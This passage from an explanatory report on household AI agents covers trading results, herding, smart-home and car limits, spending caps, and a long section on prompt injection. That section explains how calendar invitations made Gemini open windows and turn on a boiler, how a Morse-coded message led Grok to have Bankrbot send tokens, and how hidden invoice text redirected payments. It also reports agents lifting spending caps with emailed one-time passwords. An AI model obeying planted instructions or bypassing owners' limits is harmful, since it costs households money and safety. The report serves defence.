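With a year of daily returns from these runs, the standard error of alpha was typically about 7.2 percentage points, so only an alpha of about 14 points would be distinguishable from chance. An agent with a real advantage of 3 points a year would need about 23 years of equally noisy results to show it. Alpha Arena's first season lasted 16 days. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 models on live markets for 50 trading days, which is better, but nobody can rerun those days to see whether the same models would win.

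Replaying old markets solves that problem and creates others. A model may have read about the period during training. When asked how individual shares had moved in parts of 2022, without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna got the direction right 75 per cent of the time. *StockBench* (2025) avoids this by using only data from after the models' training, which leaves a shorter sample. A test can also show a false profit if it uses news before it was published. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When the test treated evening headlines as known by that afternoon's close, the rule earned 0.32 per cent a trade. With the headlines at their true times, it lost 0.067 per cent a trade. An owner who reads that an agent "beat the market" in a test on past data should ask when the agent received the news.

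Wang's results come from a single-author preprint that tested small and mid-size models, but not the GPT-6 models that Robinhood offers. Stronger models may trade better, but it is up to their sellers to show that with more than a few good weeks of trading.

### When many agents sell at once

A household's losses also depend on what other people's agents do. Economists use the term "herding" for many investors making the same trade together, because they copy one another or react alike to the same signal. If thousands of agents run on similar models and react to the same alarming headline, they may all try to sell within minutes. The price then falls, which triggers more sales by agents set to sell when losses reach a limit.

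Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told parliament's Treasury Committee in April that the Bank's testing would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In her June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could make markets more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift. She suggested that markets might need something like a kill switch for faulty AI models. She also said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

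The strongest evidence for her concern comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios. After adjusting for the gap between the share's price and its true value, they found that the more capable models responded more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so spreading money across agents from different suppliers may protect an owner less than it seems to.

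If N agents make errors of variance σ², and any two agents' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². The first term shrinks as more agents join, because independent mistakes cancel out. The second term is a floor that stays the same however many agents there are. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. Averaging ten models would bring the variance down to about 0.011. If their errors were independent, it would fall to 0.002.

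Agreement among agents helps when they are right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then told every agent, in the same eight comments, that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Because the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, the experiment measures obedience to shared bad advice as much as a natural tendency to herd.

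Other simulations are more reassuring. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models did not reproduce the large price bubbles that human traders create. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to pull their money out of a fund. Investors that ran on Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error, all pulled out even when the fund was sound, but the language models never did. When the fund's health was middling, identical language models with the same instructions made different choices because they formed different beliefs about what the others would do.

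The 2020 replay suggests that a real crash might lead the agents to make similar trades again. Wang's agents ran separately and could not see one another's trades, yet on average they moved most of their money out of stocks within five weeks. Their orders had no effect on the recorded prices, so the replay can't show how much such selling would have deepened the crash. The Bank of England is working on that question with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market with language models as portfolio managers, which BIS lists as ongoing.

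Household agents are probably too few at present to move the whole market. Robinhood's agent accounts held just over $100 million in the second quarter, which is tiny compared with the value of any large American company. But agents could move the share price of a small company. If 10,000 agents each held $1,000 of its shares and sold on the same headline, $10 million of sell orders would arrive at once. That would equal five days of normal trading for a company whose shares trade at $2 million a day.

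In such a rush, the household's 5 per cent rule would cost more than in a quiet market. The agent would place its order when the holding fell to $38,000, but with everyone else's orders ahead of it, the order might not go through until the holding was worth $37,000. If the price then recovered, the household would have lost $3,000 instead of $2,000.

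## How can outsiders turn an agent against its owner?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it looks up as a single stream of text. An outsider can plant instructions in an email, a web page or a calendar invitation without the owner's password or access to the owner's devices.

Older software keeps instructions separate from data, so a command typed into the reference field of a bank transfer is stored and printed on the statement but not carried out. An AI assistant that summarises the statement reads that command along with the owner's question and may treat it as another request. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of this weakness at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. A transfer of €0.02 carried an instruction in its description. When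 the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the instruction, and the attacker could then use the assistant to deliver a convincing phishing message. The account comes from Blue41, a security company that helped bunq fix the problem and has an interest in publicising it.

An agent can't ignore everything strangers write, because much of its work depends on that text. To pay a plumber's invoice, it has to take the amount and account number from the document and disregard anything else that reads like an instruction. Nothing in the invoice reliably distinguishes the details it needs from the instructions it should ignore.

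### The calendar attacks on Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations that made Gemini, Google's assistant, switch on a boiler, turn on lights and open windows in a flat. They used their own accounts. An attacker needed only the victim's email address, as long as the victim's calendar accepted invitations from that sender.

Google had built some protection into Gemini. A main model plans the work and calls on specialised agents for the calendar, the home and other services. Only the main model can start another agent, and the agents don't share their working text. But the main model reads what each agent returns. When the victim asked about the week's events, the calendar agent returned the invitation's title, which contained an instruction to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then turn on the boiler. The delay got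 round the rule against one agent starting another, and the boiler came on when the victim thanked Gemini.

The paper counts 14 attacks and rates the risk of each.

| Risk | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming video of the user; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing |
| High | Turning on the boiler; switching lights; locating the user; abusive messages |
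| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of the 14 attacks, or 71 per cent, rate as high or worse, although the paper's summary gives 73 per cent. The researchers did not carry out all 14 themselves. They took the disinformation attack from an earlier blog post, and they say attackers could build the worm from the email theft.

Each rating combines the worst harm an attack could do with how easy it is to mount. The researchers measured ease by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, skill, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and the victim's involvement. Nearly all the attacks averaged at least 2.5, above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". None of the six scores measures how often an attempted attack succeeds. The harm scores are also debatable. The windows rate as critical because an outsider could photograph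 the people inside; the risk of burglary alone would have rated them one level lower.

The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025, and Google added defences before they published. Gemini now requires confirmation before risky operations, including some that control devices. Google also improved its screening of web addresses and added software that looks for planted instructions. In its statement, Google calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had run them on the assistants that customers use. Google reran the original attacks and many variations internally and reported that its defences withstood them, but the statement gives no success rates.

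Nassi and colleagues separately estimated that their proposed defences would lower the risk of the windows attack from critical to medium. They assumed that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors and several months. The six scores would average 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which the attack would count as moderately likely and its risk as high.

For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) later tried the same 2,679 attacks on two generations of Google's Gemini models. About 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks came from a contest with invented scenarios. The test also did not include the confirmations that Google had added to its own product, so it does not show how well the repaired assistant resists attacks.

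*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reanalyses the calendar attack as malware with several stages. One stage is persistence, in which the invitation stays in the calendar and may trigger the attack again whenever a question about upcoming events brings it up. A household that finds its boiler running for no reason should therefore turn it off and also look for a strange invitation and delete it.

### Payments to the wrong person

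Cloudsine, a cybersecurity firm, tested a financial version of this attack in a simulated bank. Its researcher Heng Chuansong told CNA that an agent would normally extract the recipient's name, account details and amount from an invoice, then check whether the payment looked legitimate. An instruction hidden in the invoice can tell the agent to skip that check. In the test, the agent followed such instructions and redirected the funds, even though the system was not considered especially vulnerable. CNA's report doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so the test shows only that such an attack can work.

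Criminals have done the same with real money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attack on Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker first sent a Bankr membership token to the wallet of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which raised Grok's permissions. The attacker then asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. Grok passed the decoded instruction to Bankrbot, which sent the attacker three billion tokens worth about $150,000.

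That attacker chose a particular target, but others leave text on public websites for any agent that visits. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The sites are evidence of attempts, but they don't show that any agent sent money.

### How often the attacks succeed

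The largest public measurement of how often such attacks succeed comes from the contest that supplied the attacks on the two Geminis. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025, in 41 scenarios that included finance and home automation. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and conceal this in its final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools (4.82 per cent of attempts), the group that covers money and homes, than against agents that wrote code (2.51 per cent).

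Participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for an attack with a single attempt at persuasion. But the rates leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed in its message, even though an owner who learns of a forged payment this way has still lost the money. Counting these, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate.

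An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.5 per cent, 100 emails would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success. If p is 8.5 per cent, ten emails would have a 59 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who repeats a bad idea will keep failing. An attacker who has found text that works can do much better than these averages. When the researchers reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

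Most of those models now have successors. Gray Swan has repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, with unintended financial transactions among the scenarios, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested a related skill in some of the newest models by giving them payment tasks, 26 of them adversarial. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, passed all 26, and GPT-6 Luna passed two. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

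Repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 112 of the 141 scams the benchmark recorded, so it mainly measures resistance to dishonest sellers. A model could score well and still follow a hidden instruction. GPT-6 Luna's result is still worrying because Luna is Robinhood's free model. Trading shares differs from paying for data, but a household has little reason to assume that the free model is as hard to deceive as the same company's best one.

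### Email, a brokerage account and a front door

The damage from a successful injection depends on what else the agent can access. Financiarul's *Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei*, an article on the risk to companies, explains that a planted instruction can only misuse permissions the agent already has. It also warns that permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read files and send email could be made to leak the files.

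The danger is greatest when one agent reads material from strangers, holds private data and can act. Suppose the household lets its agent read and send email and unlock the front door. A stranger sends an email that looks like a delivery notice but contains instructions for the agent. If the agent obeys, it can find the family's holiday dates in their flight confirmation, send them to the stranger and unlock the door on the first night away. The stranger would have no easy way to reach the agent or learn the dates if it had no access to email. An agent with email access but no control of the lock could still reveal when the house was empty, but the stranger would have to break in.

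A fraudster can extract money from the brokerage account through a trade, even though the Robinhood tools listed in June could not move cash out of an account. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, lists unauthorised trades among the possible results of prompt injection. Suppose a fraudster owns 5,000 shares in a tiny company that normally trade at $1 each, and offers them at $2 when nobody else is selling. If a planted email makes the household's agent buy them all, the household pays $10,000. When the price returns to $1, the shares are worth $5,000 and the fraudster has kept the other $5,000. The fraudster might also learn from the agent about the $40,000 of older shares and use that knowledge in a later scam.

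Many services send login codes by email, so an agent with access to the inbox can get around limits set on other services. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies and lifted spending caps when they could read one-time passwords in the users' email.

All these attacks misuse authority that an owner has given to an agent. In October 2026, Anthropic warned of self-spreading AI software that would instead break into insecure devices directly, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV*. Anthropic said no complete version existed yet, but the software would put a badly secured television at risk even if its owner had never used an agent.

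### Training and filters

Developers train models to disregard instructions in outside material, and this has helped. In the contest, the Claude and GPT models did much better than most others. The link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack was weak and statistically insignificant, so an owner can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

Training has not made any of the tested models immune. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. Attacks that worked on the strongest model also worked on the others between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Attackers had some success imitating the markers that separate a user's words from other material, and writing false reasoning for the agent to mistake for its own.

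A filter that checks outside material before the agent acts on it can catch known attacks, such as the 63 nearly identical ones that together worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. But an attacker can change the wording. As Financiarul points out, a document can present an improper step as an urgent request or a compulsory check, with no suspicious phrase for the filter to find. The Morse code that Grok decoded would also have passed a filter that looked only for payment instructions in plain English. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods have beaten some defences that had perfect scores in earlier tests.

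Nassi and colleagues suggest running the same request twice, once with the outside material and once without, and asking the owner to confirm if the agent's actions differ. This check doesn't depend on wording. It would expose a calendar invitation that turns on a boiler, because listing the week's events should never involve the boiler. It would be less useful for invoices, because the agent has nothing to pay without the invoice, so the two runs would differ whether the bill was honest or forged.

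### Separating the plan from the material

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, limits what planted text can do even when it misleads a model. One model receives only the owner's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside material and returns only the values the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each action against a set of policies.

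If the household asks such an agent to pay the plumber's invoice, the first model writes a plan to find the invoice, read the amount and the account number, and make the payment. Text hidden in the invoice cannot add a step that unlocks the door, because the first model writes the plan without seeing the invoice. The hidden text might still make the second model return the wrong account number. A policy that allows payments only to accounts the household has used before would prevent that theft, but somebody has to write it, and it would also delay the first payment to a new plumber.

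The design suits requests whose steps the agent can work out in advance. It is harder to apply to requests like "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the right steps depend on what the messages contain. Dziemian and colleagues argue that training alone is not enough, and recommend designs that keep untrusted material from determining what an agent does next.

### Taking away one of the three powers

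A household can't redesign its agent's software, but it can usually choose what to connect.

| Power removed | What a planted email could still do |
|---|---|
| Reading messages from strangers | Nothing, though a web page could carry the same text |
| Access to private data | Trigger a bad trade or unlock the door, but not reveal when the house is empty |
| Ability to act | Distort the agent's summary or advice |

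In the third row, "action" includes opening a link or sending a message, because an agent that can do either can leak data, even if it cannot spend money or control a device. In one of the attacks on Gemini, the assistant only opened a web page, but the page's address contained the titles of six of the user's meetings, and the server recorded them.

Taking a power away from an agent also prevents it from doing useful work, since an agent that can't read email can't pay the bills that arrive there. The household could instead give one agent access to email and another control of the brokerage account and front door, but this works only if the first agent cannot pass a stranger's words to the second. In both the Gemini and Grok cases, one system acted on text that another had passed along. Gemini's calendar agent had no control over the boiler, and Bankrbot, not Grok, sent the tokens. It would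 be safer if the first agent could pass on only an amount, a date or a choice from a fixed list, which leaves no room for an instruction.

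## What should an agent be allowed to do with heating, batteries and cars?

A household can stop its agent from unlocking the front door, and the company that runs the home system can do the same for all its customers. On 16 September 2026, Google opened its smart-home platform, Google Home, to outside agents through MCP but barred them from unlocking doors. Any agent that supports MCP can connect, and Google named Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and its own Antigravity as examples.

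### What Google allows

Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that a connected agent can access every device in the home, from Nest doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs, and the history of their events. Tom's Guide reports in *Google just made a huge smart home move* that the agent can see which rooms and devices exist, check the devices' current state, control compatible ones and search past events. A parent can ask what the children did after school and get video clips. The agent can also work out how many loads of laundry the family did in a week or how long the lights stayed on.

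A record of when the lights were on also shows which evenings nobody was home, so an agent could leak when the house was empty without seeing the family's email.

The published accounts agree that agents can't unlock doors. Tom's Guide adds that they can't open garage doors or disarm security alarms, but the other reports mention only door locks, so a household with a smart garage door should check whether this limit applies to it. In late 2024, 9to5Google reported similar limits on Google's own assistant, Gemini, which could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and instead gave the user a link to the Google Home app.

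The ban is a hard limit, but it covers only one way of controlling the lock. Owners can also control locks from a web browser, according to Android Authority's *Google Home is making your smart home more controllable than ever before* (2025). An agent that operates the owner's browser while the owner is signed in might be able to control the lock that way. A ban on unlocking also doesn't cover other dangerous actions in a house, such as opening windows and switching on a boiler, both of which happened in the calendar attacks on Gemini.

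Google warns in its developer documentation that connecting an agent can cause "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". It also limits how often agents can make requests, according to Infobae's *Dispositivos de Google Home podrán ser controlados por cualquier agente IA* (2026). At launch, only American subscribers to a $20-a-month plan could connect an agent, and they first had to create a project in Google's cloud service and configure the sign-in. Google suggests asking the agent to do this configuration, but an owner who does so should review the result, because the agent has helped to set up its own permissions.

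### Home Assistant and Alexa+

Home Assistant, an open-source platform, gives the owner more choice and less protection by default. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" covers only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The other set, "Home Assistant", is available only to administrators and can read everything and perform any action, which would include unlocking a connected door.

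A new connection offers both sets of tools unless the owner changes the settings. It also offers any set that the owner's other software adds later, so installing something unrelated can expand what the agent is allowed to do. A read-only option removes the tools that change anything, but it is off by default and applies only to the main web address for agents. Each set of tools also has its own address, which ignores the option, so an agent given one of those addresses can still make changes when read-only is on.

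The household can avoid most of this by giving the agent an ordinary account, only the address for device control, and access to only the thermostat and the charger. Even then, a single connection may give the agent more tools than the owner expects. A writer for Android Authority who connected Claude to Home Assistant found that Claude could switch devices on and off, adjust the climate, manage music and timers, and broadcast notifications.

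With Alexa+, Amazon supplies both the assistant and the platform, much as some brokers supply their own trading agent, and the customer can't choose a different model. For years, Alexa has asked for a spoken PIN before unlocking a door by voice. This approval step is weak in a busy house, because anyone who overhears the PIN can repeat it.

### Remote control before agents

Companies were adjusting thermostats and car chargers remotely before AI agents could. On 30 August 2022, a hot day in Colorado, about 22,000 customers of the energy company Xcel could not change their thermostat settings for hours. They had joined a programme that paid them to let Xcel reduce their air conditioning when demand was high. Customers could normally override the change, but Xcel had declared an energy emergency that day. Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

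Xcel pointed out that the programme was voluntary, and a blackout would have left far more people without cooling. But agreeing to occasional adjustments is different from agreeing to lose control of the thermostat on the hottest day of the summer. Although a message on their thermostats alerted customers to the change at once, they could not override it without the company's permission.

Britain gave owners of car chargers firmer rights. The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, most of which took effect in June 2022, cover new chargers sold for homes and workplaces in England, Scotland and Wales. A charger must be preset to charge outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., but the owner can change the charging hours. It must also delay the start of charging by a random period of up to ten minutes, unless the owner cancels the delay. It must still be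 able to charge a car if it loses its internet connection.

The regulations also require the charger to refuse an override that would endanger somebody, but they make no such exception for the electricity company's convenience. The same principle would suit an AI agent. The device would carry out the owner's command unless it was dangerous, even if the agent had planned something else.

### Temperature floors and ceilings

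A temperature floor is the lowest temperature the agent may allow, and a ceiling is the highest. A floor matters most when a family is abroad in January and its agent turns the heating off. If the house starts at 20°C and it is −5°C outside, the temperature indoors after t hours is roughly −5 + 25e^(−t/τ), where τ measures how slowly the house loses heat. If τ is 50 hours, the house falls to 16°C in about nine hours, 5°C in 46 hours and 0°C in 80 hours. Pipes in a loft or an outside wall would freeze sooner.

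A floor of 8°C would prevent this and still save money. Heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, so when it is −5°C outside, holding 8°C takes 13/25, or 52 per cent, of the heat needed to hold 20°C. If the heat pump uses 30 kWh a day to hold 20°C, it would use about 15.6 kWh to hold 8°C. At 30 cents per kWh, turning the heating off completely would save a further $66 over two weeks. An agent that counts only the electricity bill would turn it off to save the $66 and risk a burst pipe, which could cost thousands.

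The minimum indoor temperature should be higher when people are at home. The World Health Organization recommends at least 18°C in cool climates, and more for vulnerable people such as infants and the elderly. There should also be a maximum, because an agent that misreads an instruction can overheat a nursery. Hot water needs a separate minimum, because Legionella bacteria can grow in a tank that the agent keeps lukewarm to save energy.

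The thermostat should enforce these limits. Google's Nest thermostats have a setting called safety temperatures, which starts the heating below a chosen temperature even when the thermostat is off. This minimum is a hard limit only if the agent cannot change the setting.

### Switching limits and random delays

If electricity prices change every five minutes, an agent that follows them closely could switch the heat pump on and off all day. Frequent starts wear out the compressor, the pump's most expensive moving part. A rule that the pump must run for at least ten minutes and then stay off for at least ten limits it to three starts an hour, whatever the agent requests.

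Many heat pumps have a timer of this kind, but an agent that controls the pump through a smart plug can cut its power partway through a cycle. The household should instead connect the agent to the thermostat or the pump's own controls. Google's limit on requests is not a substitute, because an agent could stay well below, say, 60 requests an hour and still restart a compressor far too often.

Agents in different homes can also strain the grid by acting at the same moment. If cheap electricity starts at 1 a.m. and 10,000 agents each start a 7 kW car charger then, demand rises by 70 MW within seconds. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by about 7 MW a minute, which gives grid operators and power stations time to respond. The average delay is five minutes, which hardly matters for a car that has until 7 a.m. to charge.

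The charger should choose the delay, not the agent. Language models tend to pick certain numbers more often than others when asked for a random one, so thousands of agents using the same model might all choose a delay of seven minutes. This herding is much easier to prevent with chargers than with trades, because a car owner loses almost nothing by waiting ten minutes, while a seller in a falling market may lose a lot.

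### Manual override and safe states

An override should work without the agent, the internet or an account. A dial on the wall meets that test, unlike a button in an app, which a guest may not have and which may not work when the broadband is down. The override must also last. Somebody who turns the heating up at 6 p.m. does not control it if the agent turns it down at 6.05 because the price has risen. A sensible rule would keep the manual setting for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, or until somebody in the house cancels it.

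In its release notes, Google (2026) describes a one-tap control that pauses a Nest thermostat's use of outdoor temperatures without changing the long-term settings. This is a good pattern for agents too, because people are more willing to use an override when they don't have to rebuild a schedule afterwards.

Each device also needs a safe state for when the agent is stopped or disconnected. Switching off would be the wrong choice for most devices in the house.

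| Device | Safe state | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | Follows the thermostat's own schedule, within the floor and ceiling | The pipes freeze |
| Home battery | Stops selling power and keeps a reserve | The house has no power in a blackout |
| Car | Stops selling power and charges to an agreed minimum | The family can't use the car in the morning |
| Front door | Stays locked from outside and opens by hand from inside | A burglar gets in, or the family can't get out of a fire |

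A device can't easily distinguish a disconnected agent from one that has nothing to change. Commands that expire solve this problem. If a command to turn down the heating lasts 30 minutes, the agent must renew it every half-hour, or the thermostat returns to its own schedule. In the cold house above, half an hour without heat would lower the temperature by about a quarter of a degree.

Stored rules need the opposite precaution. According to Infobae, Home Assistant's connection lets agents create automations that the platform then runs by itself. An automation that sells power from the car every evening would keep running after the agent lost its connection. Google does not yet let outside agents create automations, so an agent on its platform leaves fewer instructions behind.

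Owners also need to know when a device has stopped responding. In April, Google added a prompt on the device's page in the app that shows when an expired link to the manufacturer's service has put the device offline. A family on holiday may not see the prompt, so devices still need limits that work when nobody is looking at a phone.

### How much power to sell from the car

A household with a suitable car and a two-way charger can store power in the car's battery and sell it. If the car is charged to 48 kWh and power sells for $0.30 per kWh, an agent that must leave at least 30 kWh in the battery can sell 18 kWh for $5.40. Lowering that minimum to 12 kWh lets the agent sell 36 kWh for $10.80. The car uses 0.18 kWh per km, so until it recharges, the household has 100 km less range in exchange for the extra $5.40.

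The household also has to buy the power back. If a tenth of the electricity is lost in charging, refilling the battery takes 20 kWh from the grid after the smaller sale and 40 kWh after the larger one. The table uses an assumed night price of $0.12 per kWh.

| | 30 kWh floor | 12 kWh floor |
|---|---|---|
| Power sold | 18 kWh | 36 kWh |
| Income | $5.40 | $10.80 |
| Cost of refilling | $2.40 | $4.80 |
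| Income less refilling | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Range left after the sale | 167 km | 67 km |

The lower floor is therefore worth only $3 more a night, before counting battery wear. If wear costs 5 cents per kWh sold, the difference falls to $2.10.

If a relative is taken to a hospital 60 km away late in the evening, the family can drive there and back with 30 kWh in the battery. With 12 kWh, they can get there but have to charge before driving home. In winter, when a car may use 0.25 kWh per km, 12 kWh would take them only 48 km. If the family has to pay $150 for a taxi whenever the car has too little charge, the lower floor loses money overall when this happens more often than one night in 50, ignoring wear.

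The larger sale also leaves less spare time for recharging. At 7 kW, selling 36 kWh takes just over five hours, so the price would have to stay at $0.30 for most of the evening. Recharging from 1 a.m. would then take until about 6.43 a.m., 17 minutes before seven. After the smaller sale, the car would be charged by 3.51 a.m., so it could lose its connection for three hours and still be ready by seven.

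An agent that misread the time would fail to carry out the charging plan without breaking the floor. In May, Google fixed a problem in which Gemini confused a.m. and p.m. when setting alarms. The same error in a charging plan could leave the car with 30 kWh at seven in the morning and 48 kWh at seven in the evening. The household therefore needs a second limit, a minimum charge by a certain time, which the car or charger can meet even if the agent stays offline. This limit has to be set in a device that can read the battery level, which many ordinary home chargers can't do.

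The home battery also needs a reserve. If it holds 10 kWh, the household might keep 4 kWh for power cuts. That would run a fridge, a few lights and the internet router for 20 hours at a total of 200 watts, while selling it would earn $1.20.

### Charging, warming, unlocking and driving

An agent that manages a car's charging doesn't need to be able to open its doors. Tesla's developer documentation has listed one permission for managing charging and another for sending other commands, such as unlocking and remote start. A household that wants cheap charging can grant only the first. An agent that also warms the cabin needs the broader permission, which includes unlocking.

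Home Assistant can connect to some cars, so an agent with access to Home Assistant's broader set of tools may be able to unlock the car, even if the owner meant to use the agent only for lights.

Warming an electric car's cabin drains its battery. At 2 kW, an hour of heating takes 2 kWh, or about 11 km of range, and a heater left on overnight could use most of a 30 kWh reserve. In 2016 the security researcher Troy Hunt showed that anybody who knew a Nissan Leaf's identification number could turn on its heating or air conditioning over the internet. Nissan took the app's service offline. A 20-minute limit enforced by the car would keep the loss to less than 1 kWh each time, although the agent would also need a limit on how often it could restart the heating. Petrol cars need a stricter rule because warming one means running the engine, which can fill a closed garage with carbon monoxide.

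Unlocking a car gives strangers access to it and its contents. In 2024 Sam Curry and other researchers showed they could remotely unlock and start millions of Kia cars using little more than a number plate. They exploited a flaw in Kia's dealer systems, which Kia fixed before they published. The flaw involved no AI agent, but if an agent has permission to unlock a car, an attacker could also try to unlock it by putting instructions in text the agent reads.

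Moving a car remotely can injure people as well as damage property. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon feature drives a car across a car park to its owner while the owner holds down a button in the phone app. In January 2025, America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation covering about 2.6 million Teslas after reports of crashes. In some, the car failed to detect posts or parked vehicles, and the user had too little time to stop it. The investigation concerned cars summoned by people, not by AI agents. But the feature relies on a person to watch the car and release the button to stop it, and an agent that sent the command for the owner would remove that safeguard.

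Carmakers' dashboard assistants have had less power than this. When Tesla added xAI's Grok in July 2025, Grok could talk but not issue commands to the car. In December, Tesla let it set and change navigation destinations. A wrong destination wastes time, but the driver can see it on the screen and ignore it.

An agent built on a language model should not steer or brake a car. Each of its tool requests can take a second or more, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres a second. Automated driving systems, which run inside the car, react far faster and need their own safety tests. A household agent might reasonably choose the destination and have the battery ready, but a person should start the journey.

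For the hypothetical household, this means allowing only charging above the floor and short periods of cabin heating. The household loses some convenience because the agent can't open the boot for a delivery, but a courier can leave the parcel somewhere else.

### Whose instructions count in a shared home

Most homes have more than one person, and an agent usually acts through the account of whoever connected it. In Google Home, administrators have full control and members have less. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* reports that members can include children under 13, who can turn on lights or unlock the front door when they get home from school. A ten-year-old can therefore be allowed to open a door that Claude may not. This difference makes some sense because the child is standing at the door, while an agent could open it from anywhere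 in response to a sentence in an email.

Problems start when an agent takes requests from everyone but acts with one person's authority. If an administrator connects the agent and a kitchen speaker passes it whatever people say, the agent may carry out a visitor's request with the administrator's permissions. Having the agent guess who is speaking isn't a reliable fix. It is safer to give the shared speaker an account that can do only what a visitor may do.

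Adults with equal rights can also disagree. Suppose one partner sets the car's floor at 12 kWh to earn more and the other sets it at 30 kWh because of an elderly parent. If the agent obeys the latest instruction, the partner who wanted 30 kWh may discover that the floor was lowered only when the car is nearly empty. The household could let either adult raise the floor but require both to agree before lowering it. In the example above, that rule costs at most $3 a night. The same rule works for the temperature floor, but it can't settle whether the living room should be at 19°C or 21°C. The agent should leave that dial where the people in the room have set it.

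The New York Times reported in 2018 that abusers were using internet-connected thermostats, locks, lights and cameras to harass and watch their partners, sometimes after moving out. An agent could make this easier, because it can follow a standing instruction to change the temperature at night without anyone opening an app. If the abuser set up the system, a rule that the administrator's choices always override other residents' would help the abuser. Anyone who lives in the home should be able to turn the heating back on by hand and see which account sent a command.

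The same concern applies to agents that only read. Google's suggested questions for its own assistant include when the nanny came home and "Where is my wife's car?" An outside agent with access to the cameras and event history could answer similar questions every day without being asked again. Google requires a household manager to give separate authorisation before an outside agent can use data on recognised faces. That protects the manager's choice, but the wife and the nanny should have one too. A household can give them one by keeping the agent from accessing the cameras unless every adult recorded has agreed.

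## How should limits on spending and trading be set and enforced?

The owner has to choose limits on an agent's spending and trading, and a broker, bank or payment company has to enforce them, because spending and trading have no physical limit. An agent can place a $10,000 order as easily as a $10 one, whereas a 7 kW car charger cannot deliver more than 7 kW, whatever the agent requests.

### What each limit prevents

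The separate account caps the total loss at the $10,000 it holds. The other limits control how quickly and in what ways the agent can lose that money.

A cap on each action stops a single large mistake, such as an order with an extra zero. The company that enforces the cap has to work out the order's value itself. The agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its whole holding thinking it was sending about $300, so a cap that relied on the agent's own figure would have let the payment through. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes payment software that reads the recipient and the amount from the transaction it is about to sign and ignores the figures the agent declares.

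A cap per period stops small losses from adding up. A rolling cap, which counts everything spent in the previous 30 days, also stops an agent from spending two months' allowance just before and after a monthly reset.

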